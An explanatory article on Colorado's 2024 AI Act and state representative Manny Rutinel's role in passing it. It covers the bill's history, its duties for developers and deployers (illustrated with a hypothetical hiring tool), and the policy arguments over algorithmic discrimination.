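# Manny Rutinel's case for regulating algorithmic discrimination in high-risk AI

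## Rutinel and the passage of Colorado's 2024 AI law

Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, was a state law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, medical care or a place in school. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat then in his first year as a state representative, was one of the bill's two lead sponsors in the Colorado House. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, making Colorado the first US state with broad rules for the companies that build and use such systems. The legislature repealed the Act in May 2026, before those rules took effect, and replaced it with a different law.

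According to his caucus biography, the Colorado House Democrats' *Manny Rutinel*, Rutinel worked as an economist for the US Army Corps of Engineers, then earned a law degree from Yale, then took on corporate polluters at Earthjustice, an environmental group. The biography lists his priorities as environmental justice, affordability and civil rights. His House district included Commerce City, Welby and other parts of Adams County, near Denver. Ballotpedia's *Manny Rutinel* reports that a Democratic vacancy committee chose him for the seat on 9 October 2023 to replace Dafna Michaelson Jenet, who later co-sponsored the AI bill in the state Senate. He had been a legislator for six months when the bill appeared. On 3 November 2026 he won a seat in Congress, beating the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (2026).

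### The basic terms

As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) centers on algorithmic discrimination, which it defines as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait. These traits include race, sex, age, disability, religion, limited English proficiency, reproductive health and veteran status. For example, a hiring program trained on a company's past hires, most of them men, could rank women below equally qualified men. That result could qualify even if nobody intended it, because the definition covers impact as well as treatment. But the impact must be unlawful, so the definition relies on existing discrimination law to determine what counts. The definition excludes a company's tests of its own system for bias and efforts to widen an applicant pool to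 increase diversity.

The Act defines a consequential decision as one that materially affects whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, lending or other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or that materially affects their price or terms. For example, a landlord who rejects a rental application is making a consequential decision.

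A high-risk AI system is one that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. The label depends on how the system is used more than on how advanced it is. A fairly simple program that scores loan applicants is high-risk if the lender relies on the score, while a much more capable chatbot helping someone write a wedding toast is not. To be a substantial factor, the system's output has to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome, so a system can be covered even if a human makes the final decision. Spell-checkers, calculators, spreadsheets and many other everyday tools are exempt unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one.

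The Act splits responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer, such as a software company that sells a tenant-screening program, builds or substantially modifies an AI system. A deployer, such as a landlord who uses that program to screen applicants, uses a high-risk system. A company that builds a screening tool for its own hiring is both.

### A bill from a multistate group

The Colorado bill grew out of a bipartisan group of legislators from several states, according to *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024), a report from The Sum & Substance, a Colorado business and politics news site. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, formed the group, which began meeting in the summer of 2023 because Congress had not acted on AI.

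Robert Rodriguez of Denver, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, wrote the bill. He had also sponsored the state's 2021 privacy law. Rodriguez and Maroney worked on their bills in parallel, and when Maroney changed the Connecticut text, Rodriguez usually changed the Colorado one to match, as The Sum & Substance reported after the final vote. The texts still differed. *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), a summary by the Connecticut business association CBIA, describes high-risk AI in Maroney's bill as a system that makes a consequential decision or is a "controlling factor" in one. Colorado's "substantial factor" looks broader, since a score can sway a decision without controlling it.

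Governor Ned Lamont effectively killed the Connecticut bill on 7 May 2024 by saying he would veto it. That left Colorado, whose own session ended the next day, to go first by itself.

Maroney's group and Rodriguez designed the policy, and Rodriguez drafted the Colorado bill and negotiated most of its changes. Rutinel and Brianna Titone of Arvada, who chaired the legislature's Joint Technology Committee, were the bill's prime sponsors in the House, responsible for presenting it, defending it and steering it to a vote. Almost all of Rutinel's documented work on the bill took place from 4 to 8 May.

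### Narrowing in the Senate

The bill that Rodriguez introduced on 10 April 2024 covered much more than discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as later amended in the House committee, includes a summary of that first version at the front. Besides setting duties for high-risk systems, the bill would have required developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to keep a policy for complying with copyright law, write a detailed summary of their training content, and tell deployers about the model's design and what it was built to optimize. Developers of systems that generate images, video or other synthetic content would have had to mark it in machine-readable form. District attorneys would have shared enforcement with the attorney general. For the first year, a company accused of a fixable violation would have had 60 days to fix it before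 facing an enforcement action.

Rodriguez rewrote the bill twice in the next three weeks. On 24 April the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's full text without objection, then advanced it 3–2 with only Democrats in favor. That version moved the start date from July to October 2025 but kept the sections on general-purpose models and synthetic content. Apart from a group of students whose support surprised Rodriguez, every witness at the hearing asked the committee to change or reject the bill.

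The full Senate then postponed its debate three times. When it took up the bill on 2 May, Rodriguez used the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024) to replace the whole text again. The amendment removed the general-purpose and synthetic-content sections and changed the start date to 1 February 2026. The remaining bill dealt with high-risk systems and included a short rule requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The Sum & Substance attributed the cuts to industry worries about overregulation and reported that Rodriguez kept the areas where he feared algorithmic discrimination would do the most damage.

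A smaller edit around the same time changed the bill's central definition, that of algorithmic discrimination. The 2 May amendment defined it as a condition in which using an AI system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. By the time the bill reached the House, using the system had to result in such treatment or impact. Companies still had a duty to guard against foreseeable risks, but the harm was now actual discrimination rather than an increased risk of it. By then, the attorney general had also become the sole enforcer, and the 60-day period for fixing violations was gone.

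The Senate passed the bill 23–11 on 3 May. It went to the House the same day, with the session due to end on 8 May.

### The House hearing of 4 May

The House assigned the bill to its Committee on State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs, on which Rutinel served. The committee met the next day, a Saturday, and Titone and Rutinel began their presentation at 6:12 p.m. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists the meeting's speakers, motions and votes but does not quote the sponsors.

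Seventeen witnesses followed, and only one supported the bill as it stood. Eleven wanted amendments, four opposed it, and one, from the attorney general's department, was neutral. The opponents included both the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Those asking for amendments included the trade group TechNet, the state's bankers and hospitals, the ACLU of Colorado, and the governor's own Office of Information Technology.

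Rutinel then moved two amendments in the committee. Titone explained the first, L.007, which dealt with insurers. Colorado already had a law on insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data, and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* treated any insurer subject to that law as complying with the new one. The amendment passed without objection.

Rutinel explained the second, L.006, himself. It is one page of small edits, also titled Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment*, and most of them made the bill stricter:

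- Companies could no longer withhold "other confidential or proprietary information" from the disclosures that the bill required. They could still protect trade secrets and anything that state or federal law shields from disclosure.
- A deployer that withheld information on those grounds had to tell the consumer so and give a basis for it.
- When the attorney general asked a developer or deployer for its documents, the company had 90 days to hand them over. The earlier text had set no deadline.
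- An exemption for AI systems that meet federal agency standards now applied only where those standards were about as strict as the bill's own requirements, or stricter.
- An exemption for technology that communicates in natural language, such as a chatbot, now covered only technology that communicates with consumers.
- A company that wanted to defend itself by showing that it had found its own violation, through testing or internal review for instance, now had to have cured the violation too.

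The last of the six edits, which added the words "and cures," may be the most important. Under the earlier wording, a company that followed a recognized risk-management framework could apparently have discovered that its system was discriminating, done nothing, and still claimed the defense. The edits on withholding also matter, because much of the bill consisted of disclosure requirements, and almost any company can call a document confidential.

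It is hard to say how much of this was Rutinel's own work. He explained the amendment and moved it, but the individual changes are unattributed, and some could have come from Rodriguez, Titone, or people who had asked for them. The amendment is still the clearest evidence of what he did on the bill beyond sponsoring it and voting for it.

The amendment passed 10–1 at 7:35 p.m., less than four minutes after Rutinel began explaining it. Brandi Bradley, a Republican, seconded it, and all three Republicans on the committee voted for it. Elisabeth Epps, a Denver Democrat, cast the only vote against. Rutinel's motion to send the bill to the full House also passed, 7–4, but all three Republicans joined Epps in voting no.

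### The final votes

The House made further changes on the floor on 7 and 8 May, some of which again added to developers' duties. The committee's version required developers to give deployers a statement of the system's intended uses. In the Colorado General Assembly's final text, the statement covers reasonably foreseeable uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses, and developers must also supply any other information deployers need to comply with the law.

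On 8 May, the last day of the session, the House passed the bill 41–22, with two members absent. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that 39 Democrats and two Republicans voted yes, and 16 Republicans and six Democrats voted no. The Sum & Substance described the six opponents from Rutinel's own party as a mix of moderates and civil-rights advocates. In the same report, Rutinel describes the bill more than he argues for it, explaining what it would require of developers and deployers and adding that only the attorney general could enforce it.

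The Senate still had to agree to the House's changes, and it did so the same day. The vote history on the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows a 35–0 vote to accept the changes and then a 28–7 vote to pass the bill again. The bill received five more votes than it had in the Senate on 3 May, before the House made it stricter in several places. The insurance amendment may have helped, or some senators may have preferred the later text, but the vote history doesn't include senators' reasons.

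The bill reached Polis on 13 May. He was a former internet entrepreneur and not an obvious ally, and his technology office had spent the spring asking for a task force to study the subject instead. He had until 7 June to sign or veto the bill, and signed it on 17 May, a little over five weeks after Rodriguez introduced it. Companies had until 1 February 2026 to prepare.

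## What the 2024 law required of developers and deployers

The Sum & Substance reported Rutinel's summary of the bill in May 2024. He said developers had to give deployers detailed information about their systems, document the discrimination risks, publish a statement on how they managed those risks, and tell the attorney general if they discovered a significant risk of discrimination. Deployers, he said, had to adopt risk-management policies, review their systems every year, tell consumers when AI was making a consequential decision, and offer appeals. This summary is mostly right, but it omits the duty of reasonable care that both groups owed, the impact assessments, and a rejected person's rights to an explanation and to correct wrong data, though the reporter may have cut these.

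None of these duties ever applied, because the legislature repealed the Act first. A made-up case helps to show how they would have worked.

### A hiring tool that favors men

Suppose a software company sells a résumé-screening tool to a Denver employer with 300 staff. Five hundred men and 500 women, all Colorado residents, apply for jobs. The tool recommends 200 of the men (40%) and 130 of the women (26%), and the employer interviews only those applicants. A woman is therefore 65% as likely as a man to get an interview. Under the law, the tool is a high-risk system, the software company is its developer, and the employer is its deployer.

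A common benchmark for such ratios is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines on employee selection that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), applies along with other agencies. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Here the threshold is 32%, or 160 women, and the tool advanced 30 fewer.

The rule has exceptions. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If the tool had advanced 8 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women, the ratio would be slightly worse, at 0.625, but chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 applicants, a gap as wide as 40% against 26% would arise by chance only a few times in a million. Even then, the employer could defend the tool under the guidelines by validating it, which means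 showing that its scores relate to job performance. If an equally valid method had less adverse impact, the employer should use that method.

The 2024 Act set no numerical threshold of its own and relied on existing discrimination law. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) pointed out in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that deployers could choose their own tests for bias as long as they did and documented the assessments. New York City's law on automated hiring, by contrast, prescribes particular audits. A ratio of 0.65 would therefore have been a serious warning sign under the Act, but it wouldn't have proved a violation.

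The benchmark is now in doubt. According to OPM, the federal government's personnel office, the Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. OPM then removed references to them from its rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect, but there was no final rule at the time.

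### What the developer had to do

The software company had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the tool's intended and contracted uses. Rice and colleagues thought this was probably not strict liability, under which a company is liable for a bad result however careful it was. They expected enforcers to weigh a company's precautions against the circumstances and industry standards. NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general, read the Act more strictly and said it made it unlawful for an AI system to cause discriminatory treatment or impact in a consequential decision. Rice and colleagues' reading fits the enacted text better, because the sections on developers and deployers impose a duty of care and do not separately ban discriminatory outcomes.

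Most of the developer's other duties involved paperwork. The Colorado General Assembly's final text required documentation for deployers, which for the hiring tool would have covered:

- the general types of data behind the tool, such as past hiring records, and how the company checked that data for bias
- the tests it ran before selling the tool, and what it did to reduce the risk of discrimination
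- the tool's purpose, benefits, intended outputs and known limitations
- how a person should use and monitor the tool, and how they should not use it

The company also had to supply, where feasible, whatever the employer needed for its own impact assessment. It had to provide only a summary of the training data, not the data. It could withhold trade secrets, legally protected information, and anything whose disclosure would create a security risk for the company. A company that built a tool only for its own hiring did not have to write these documents.

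Developers would have had to disclose much less to the public. The law required them to post a statement listing the types of high-risk systems they offered and summarizing how they managed the discrimination risks, and to update it within 90 days of substantially modifying any of those systems.

The reporting duty was narrower than Rutinel's reference to a "significant risk" suggests. It applied when a developer's own testing showed that a system already in use had caused algorithmic discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or when a deployer sent the developer a credible report that the system had caused it. The developer then had at most 90 days to disclose the risks to the attorney general and to all known deployers and other developers of the system. According to Rice and colleagues, the Connecticut bill would not have required developers to alert the attorney general.

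The Act did not require deployers to report problems to the developer. If the Denver employer discovered that the tool was discriminating, it could tell the attorney general without telling the software company, whose other customers might keep using the tool, unaware of the problem.

### What the employer had to do

The employer also owed reasonable care, and its duty extended beyond the tool's intended and contracted uses. It had to run a risk-management program that documented the principles, processes and staff it relied on to find and reduce discrimination risks, and to keep the program up to date. The program had to be reasonable in light of a recognized framework, such as the AI risk guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. What counted as reasonable also depended on the employer's size and the sensitivity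 of its data, so a 300-person company could presumably have run a less extensive program than a national bank.

Next came the impact assessment. As far as the employer reasonably knew or could find out, it had to describe:

- the tool's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps it had taken against them
- the kinds of data the tool processed, its outputs, and any data the employer had used to customize it
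- any metrics for the tool's performance and known limitations
- what the employer did to tell applicants about the tool
- how it monitored the tool after launch and dealt with problems

The employer had to complete an assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification becoming available. An assessment after a modification also had to explain how closely the employer's use had matched the developer's intended uses. The employer could hire someone else to do the assessment, cover several similar systems in one document, or reuse a reasonably similar assessment from another law. It had to keep the records for three years after it last used the tool.

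Besides completing the assessment, which described the tool and its risks, an employer had to check each year whether the tool was causing discrimination. An employer that compared results by sex would have found the gap between 40% and 26% during this review, if not sooner. But the Act did not spell out that comparison, and a less careful employer might have checked something else.

Some publicity about the law misstated these duties. The enacted text assigned both annual reviews and impact assessments to deployers. A press release on Rutinel's website, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), described annual reviews as a way to keep developers accountable and said both developers and deployers would conduct impact assessments. The show notes for a podcast interview with Rutinel, AI Today's *AI Accountability & Colorado's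 Trailblazing AI Consumer Law*, also assigned impact assessments to developers, though the hosts wrote those notes. Rutinel's summary in May described the annual reviews correctly.

If the employer discovered that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had up to 90 days to notify the attorney general. When the 90 days began could have been hard to determine. The employer would know the ratio was 0.65 as soon as it calculated it, but whether the impact was unlawful could depend on a validation study that took months. The developer's duty had a lower threshold, since it was enough that the tool was "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination. The Act did not expressly require the employer to stop using the tool in the meantime, but the employer would have struggled to show reasonable care if it carried on without investigating.

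The employer also had to post a public statement describing its high-risk systems, how it managed their risks, and what information it collected and used. If it deliberately changed the tool in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, for example by retraining it on the records of a mostly male workforce, it also took on the developer's duties.

### What a rejected woman could demand

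The employer had to tell every applicant about the tool before making a decision. The notice had to state the tool's purpose and the nature of the decision, describe the tool in plain language, and give contact details and directions to the employer's public statement. Where Colorado's privacy law gave people a right to opt out of this kind of profiling, the employer had to mention that right. It had to provide the information in every language it normally used with consumers, and in a format accessible to people with disabilities.

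A woman whom the employer then rejected could demand three more things:

- **An explanation.** The employer had to give the main reasons for the decision, including how much the tool contributed and in what way, what type of data it processed, and where the data came from.
- **A correction.** If the tool had read her 12 years of experience as 2, she could have the error fixed.
- **An appeal.** A human had to be able to review the decision if that was technically feasible. The employer could refuse an appeal only if it was not in her best interest, for example because a delay might endanger her life, which is hard to imagine in hiring.

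Rice and colleagues expected companies and advocates to ask the attorney general to clarify "technically feasible" and "best interest." The Act did not guarantee that the reviewer would reach a different result.

She did not have to show discrimination to use any of these rights, and the 300 rejected men had them too. But the rights would have done little to reveal the pattern. She might have been told that the tool gave her a low score because of her work history, without learning that 26% of women advanced, compared with 40% of men. She had no right to see those rates or the employer's impact assessment. The attorney general could demand the assessment, but the public could not get it under the state's open-records law.

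She couldn't sue under the Act either, because it created no private right of action. But the Act didn't change her existing rights, so she could still bring a claim under ordinary discrimination law. Rice and colleagues asked whether someone in her position could use the Act's disclosures to support such a claim, and thought a court might have to decide.

A separate rule covered any AI system intended to interact with consumers, such as a chatbot that schedules interviews, whether or not it was high-risk. Companies had to tell people they were dealing with an AI unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The Sum & Substance reported that Alejandra Beatty, president of the Boulder Area Labor Council, was disappointed that Rodriguez had cut such a requirement, but the final text contains it. The rule was broader than Utah's 2024 rule, which Rice and colleagues describe as covering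 only generative AI.

### Who was exempt

Small deployers got the most practical exemption. An employer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent staff could skip the risk-management program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the public statement. To qualify, it had to use the tool as the developer intended and not train it on its own data. If the tool kept learning, the data had to come from elsewhere. The employer also had to share with consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had given it. As a result, a job applicant at a 40-person firm might have seen an impact assessment, while an applicant at the 300-person employer had no right to one. The small firm still owed reasonable care, notice, explanations, corrections and appeals.

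Some industries could rely on other regulation. Banks and credit unions, like the insurers in the House committee's amendment, counted as compliant if their regulators examined them under AI rules that were at least as strict as the Act's and required regular audits for discrimination and steps to reduce it. The Act also exempted systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved. For health-care providers, it exempted AI recommendations that a provider had to take action to implement and that were "not considered to be high risk." Rice and colleagues found it unclear whether this phrase matched the Act's own definition of a high-risk system.

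The law mostly exempted work for the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and NASA, unless the system helped decide who got a job or a home. It also let companies use fraud prevention tools that did not involve facial recognition, fix technical errors, and test systems before release, as long as the tests were not under real-world conditions. A company that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

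### The presumption, the defense and the penalty

A company that met its specific duties gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. If the attorney general sued the Denver employer, the employer could show that it had the required program, assessments, reviews and notices. The attorney general would then have to show that the employer had still failed to use reasonable care. An annual review that recorded the 0.65 ratio, followed by a year of inaction, would be good evidence of that failure.

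To use the affirmative defense, a company that had violated the Act had to find the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review, and then cure it. The Act did not define "cure," but for the hiring tool it might have meant correcting the scores and reconsidering the 370 women the employer had rejected. The company also had to be following a recognized risk framework, and it carried the burden of proof. Rice and colleagues describe NIST's framework as sufficient by itself, but the defense lists NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that a company relying on those two standards needed both.

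The Sum & Substance reported that Patrick Geselbracht of Slalom Consulting complained to the House committee that an amendment had removed developers' opportunity to cure discrimination. The final Act had no guaranteed grace period, but a company that found and fixed its own violation could still cite that in its defense.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and each violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer-protection law. The attorney general could also write rules on most of the Act's requirements. The text made this rulemaking optional, although The Sum & Substance reported that the bill would launch it.

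The penalty statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, allows up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer or transaction separately. The limit is $50,000 when the victim is elderly. A 2019 law raised these limits from $2,000 and $10,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* summary. If the Denver employer had sent no explanation to any of its 670 rejected applicants, its maximum penalty at the standard rate would have been $13.4 million. A court could have imposed much less, and the money would have gone to the state's general fund rather than to the applicants.

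## Rutinel's reasons for the law and the objections to them

Rutinel gave his fullest explanation for backing the 2024 Act on 4 June 2024, after Polis had signed it, in a four-sentence statement in a Manny for Colorado press release. He said AI could improve people's lives in many ways, but people had to develop and use it ethically. The law would protect "workers, tenants, and other consumers from biased and unfair AI systems," he said, and so let the technology grow "more safely and sustainably." He worried that "hidden and powerful algorithms" would carry the racism, sexism and ableism of the past into the future. He called the law a crucial step toward making technology work "for everyone, not just a privileged few."

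He repeated that last phrase to CPR News, a Colorado public radio newsroom, in a 2024 story that Michigan Public also ran as *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness*. "We still have a lot to do," he said, calling the law "a really significant and robust first step." According to the episode description of his AI Today interview, he hoped that other states would watch how Colorado adopted and received the law, and that the law would set a national standard. Rodriguez went further in the June release, calling the law an example for the rest of the country.

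The argument depends on the claims that algorithms reproduce old discrimination and that the people affected often can't see it happening. Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, explained both in its 2024 podcast *Talking Tech with Grace Gedye and Matt Scherer On AI Governance*. He said that many tools look for patterns in past decisions and that their makers often make little effort to learn what makes someone good at a job, so old biases tend to carry over. He added that bias is hard to remove because forcing equal selection rates can make a tool less accurate or worse at finding the best candidates from disadvantaged groups.

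On secrecy, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports described lawsuits by people whom landlords rejected because screening software confused them with someone who had a similar name and a criminal record. They found the mistake only because consumer credit law gave them a way to do so. These cases involve errors rather than bias, but they show why a rejected applicant might need the kind of explanation the Act required.

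In the release, Titone said safeguards would help the technology grow by building trust and limiting the damage that poor development does to the whole industry. Rutinel did not explain there how they would help, but he offered a different reason two years later in a candidate interview with The Colorado Sun (2026). He said the AI laws he had passed and co-sponsored set "a reasonable floor that all businesses have to abide by," so nobody could undercut a company "doing the right thing." Testing a hiring tool for bias costs money, and a company that skips the testing can charge less. A rule that applies to every company removes that advantage, though that doesn't show the rule is worth its cost.

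### Evidence on hiring and lending

Rutinel cited no studies in the release, and the other sponsors also treated the problem as established. Rodriguez told a Senate committee that bias existed in AI systems for housing, bank loans and job applications, according to the Gazette's *Colorado small businesses express worry about bill seeking to combat 'algorithmic discrimination'*. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez's Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence* added health coverage. Titone's example for CPR News was software that gave people an advantage "if your name is Jared and you played lacrosse." Researchers have tested the claim more carefully and found mixed results.

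In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) gave more than 500 publicly available résumés names associated with Black or white men or women. They then used three language models to measure how closely the résumés matched 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. The models significantly favored white-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, they put Black men at a disadvantage every time. These figures measure how often the models showed a preference, not how many people would lose jobs because of it. The experiment simulated hiring and didn't test a product that employers were using.

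An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the harm in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' race and gender assigned at random. Black men scored lower than similarly qualified applicants, but women scored higher than similarly qualified men. With a fixed cutoff score, the biases could change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. This is much smaller than the 14-point gap in the hypothetical Denver employer's case, but it could still affect 10 to 30 people in every thousand. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the size and even the direction of the bias may have changed.

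Both studies support Rutinel's concern about race. They conflict on gender, and a preference for women is hard to explain as a continuation of past sexism. Bias seems to depend on the model and the task, which is a better reason to test each system than to assume whom it will hurt.

Evidence from lending, however, suggests that automation can reduce racial disparities. Howell, Kuchler, Snitkof and colleagues (*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government backed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from highly automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial animosity. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. The researchers concluded that automation had removed some human bias,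 made small loans easier to offer and extended banks' geographic reach.

The lenders in that program faced no credit risk, so they had little need for software that predicts who will repay. Biased historical data could do the most harm in such predictions. Even so, the study counts against the assumption that an automated decision is less fair than the human one it replaces. Rutinel did not make that claim in his recorded remarks. But a law that puts extra work on companies only when they use AI could lead some of them to return to human decisions that are no fairer and are harder to check.

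### Broad definitions and start-ups

Most business groups said they shared the bill's aim but objected to its scope and cost. The bill's definition of AI covered any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Geselbracht, the Slalom consultant, told the House committee that this definition would capture technology that isn't AI, according to The Sum & Substance. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis that it could describe all software, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported.

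The law defined AI broadly, but most of its duties applied only to high-risk systems, so a program that plans delivery routes might have counted as AI without triggering them. Simple scoring software could still have triggered them, but it can discriminate too, and Rutinel's reasoning doesn't justify exempting it.

Lawmakers fixed another problem with the wording. Testifying for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, Drea Modugno (2024) objected in *SB24-205 Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* that the bill's early definition of algorithmic discrimination covered a mere increase in risk.

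The technology association was also right in its complaint that consumers could appeal any decision they disliked "simply because it was adverse," since they wouldn't know whether discrimination had caused it. In the Denver example, all 670 rejected applicants could have asked for a human review, where technically feasible. That would burden a company that bought the software to avoid reading a thousand résumés. Requiring applicants to show discrimination first would have reduced the burden, but it would have defeated much of the purpose of appeals, because applicants had no right to see the selection rates that might prove it.

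Start-up founders worried about being blamed for other companies' models. Eli Wood, who founded the software company Black Flag Design, told the Senate committee in April that his firm relied on open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. He said the bill could penalize a small business for bias that came from the original model, and that it should target the large corporations that make such models. Logan Cerkovnik of Thumper AI said the bill would effectively ban his company's platform, and that loopholes would keep it from stopping discrimination anyway.

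Eight days later, Rodriguez cut the sections on general-purpose models, which removed some of the duties on the large companies that Wood wanted the bill to target. A start-up that built a high-risk system on someone else's model still owed reasonable care, although a hidden flaw would not automatically have made it liable. But the Act's exemption for companies with fewer than 50 staff applied only to deployers, and small developers had no equivalent.

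Industry groups predicted that companies would leave Colorado or stay away. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Ruthie Barko of TechNet raised this at the House hearing. Sixteen organizations repeated the warning in a letter to Polis on 24 May (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024) and said the law created "unacceptable risk" for businesses thinking of investing in the state. Modugno argued that Colorado had more to lose than Connecticut because technology was a much larger part of its economy. The chamber's background notes cited a ranking that put Denver and Boulder ninth among US start-up hubs.

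The costs are hard to judge from these statements, which were mostly warnings and gave few figures. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cited an estimate by Will Reinhart that put the cost of a similar California measure for larger businesses at about $20,000 per company in the first year. That would be a negligible expense for a bank but could be significant for a new company with a few employees.

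Moving out of Colorado would also have helped companies less than the warnings suggest. The Act protected Colorado residents, so a company that moved its office to Texas but kept selling hiring software for jobs in Denver would still have had to comply. It could have avoided the law only by giving up its Colorado business. The law could still have put off founders and investors, who might not have studied its reach closely.

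Rutinel heard these objections, and TechNet addressed a letter to him and Titone on the day of the House hearing. He has no recorded reply from 2024. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, he and Titone made closing remarks after the witnesses, so he may have answered some of the objections then, but the summary does not record what he said. His 2026 remark about a "reasonable floor" is the closest he came to a direct answer. It responds to the fear that careful companies will lose business to careless ones, but it does little for a start-up that can't afford to meet that minimum standard.

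At a press conference in August 2025, he made a related point about a later bill, the AI Sunshine Act. "This bill doesn't ban AI, it prevents secrecy," he said, according to the ACLU of Colorado. He wanted transparency before a decision, an explanation afterward and a clear way to fix errors. These protections resemble the ones in the 2024 Act, but the new bill was meant to simplify that law.

Titone gave the fullest reply in 2024. She told The Sum & Substance that it was hard to write a perfect policy with no other to compare it to, and that the attorney general's rules could catch up with the technology before the law took effect. The industry letter raised the same rulemaking power as a concern, because companies could not know what the rules would be. Some businesses supported the law. Workday, which makes human-resources software, congratulated Polis on signing it and called it "a critical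 first step," but agreed that it needed improvement.

In its letter, the industry also argued that Colorado didn't need the law, because employment and anti-discrimination laws already protected people whatever technology a company used. Those laws did apply, but the Act added a duty to look for discrimination and tell people about the system. Scherer, an outside supporter of regulation, said the industry's position left people in a catch-22, because companies wanted proof of harm before accepting rules but opposed the disclosures that could provide it. This is probably the best reply to the claim that existing law was enough, and it fits Rutinel's concern about hidden algorithms, though Rutinel is not on record making this argument.

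### Polis on intent and state-by-state rules

Polis told lawmakers in a letter that he signed the bill "with reservations" (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). He supported the goal of preventing discrimination but warned of a "complex compliance regime" (TSS Colorado, *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*). He also had two objections of principle.

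One objection was that a company could break the law without intending to discriminate. This conflicts with Rutinel's argument, because a tool can pick up bias from old records without anyone intending it. A law that required intent would therefore miss most of the discrimination that Rutinel said he wanted to prevent.

Polis had a stronger point about fairness to companies, since a small employer may have no idea what its software has learned. But the Act already partly allowed for this by requiring reasonable care instead of perfect results. Liability for unintended effects wasn't new either. The chamber acknowledged in its notes opposing the bill that some discrimination laws already dealt with impact as well as treatment. There is no recorded reply to Polis on intent from Rutinel or the other House sponsor. On 2 May, two weeks before Polis wrote the letter, Rodriguez had told the Senate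 that he didn't know what kind of business people should have if they weren't willing to be "accountable for the systems you design."

Polis also objected to having different rules in every state. He wrote that a "patchwork across the country" could hold back innovation and competition, and that the federal government was better placed to protect consumers. Rodriguez addressed this objection at the April hearing, saying that Congress had not acted and that each year of delay would make the technology "more engrained" and "harder … to unravel." Titone pointed to Colorado's right-to-repair laws, which help owners fix their own equipment. She said the state had passed them before any national law, and that the federal government was now looking at that model.

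Rutinel hoped for a national standard, which puts him close to Polis on the goal, but the two differed on whether a state should go first. In May 2024 there was not yet much of a patchwork of state laws. Fortune (2024) reported that only one of seven state bills against AI discrimination in consequential decisions had passed. Because that one was Colorado's, business groups could more easily call the state an outlier, and Rutinel had more trouble showing that others would follow.

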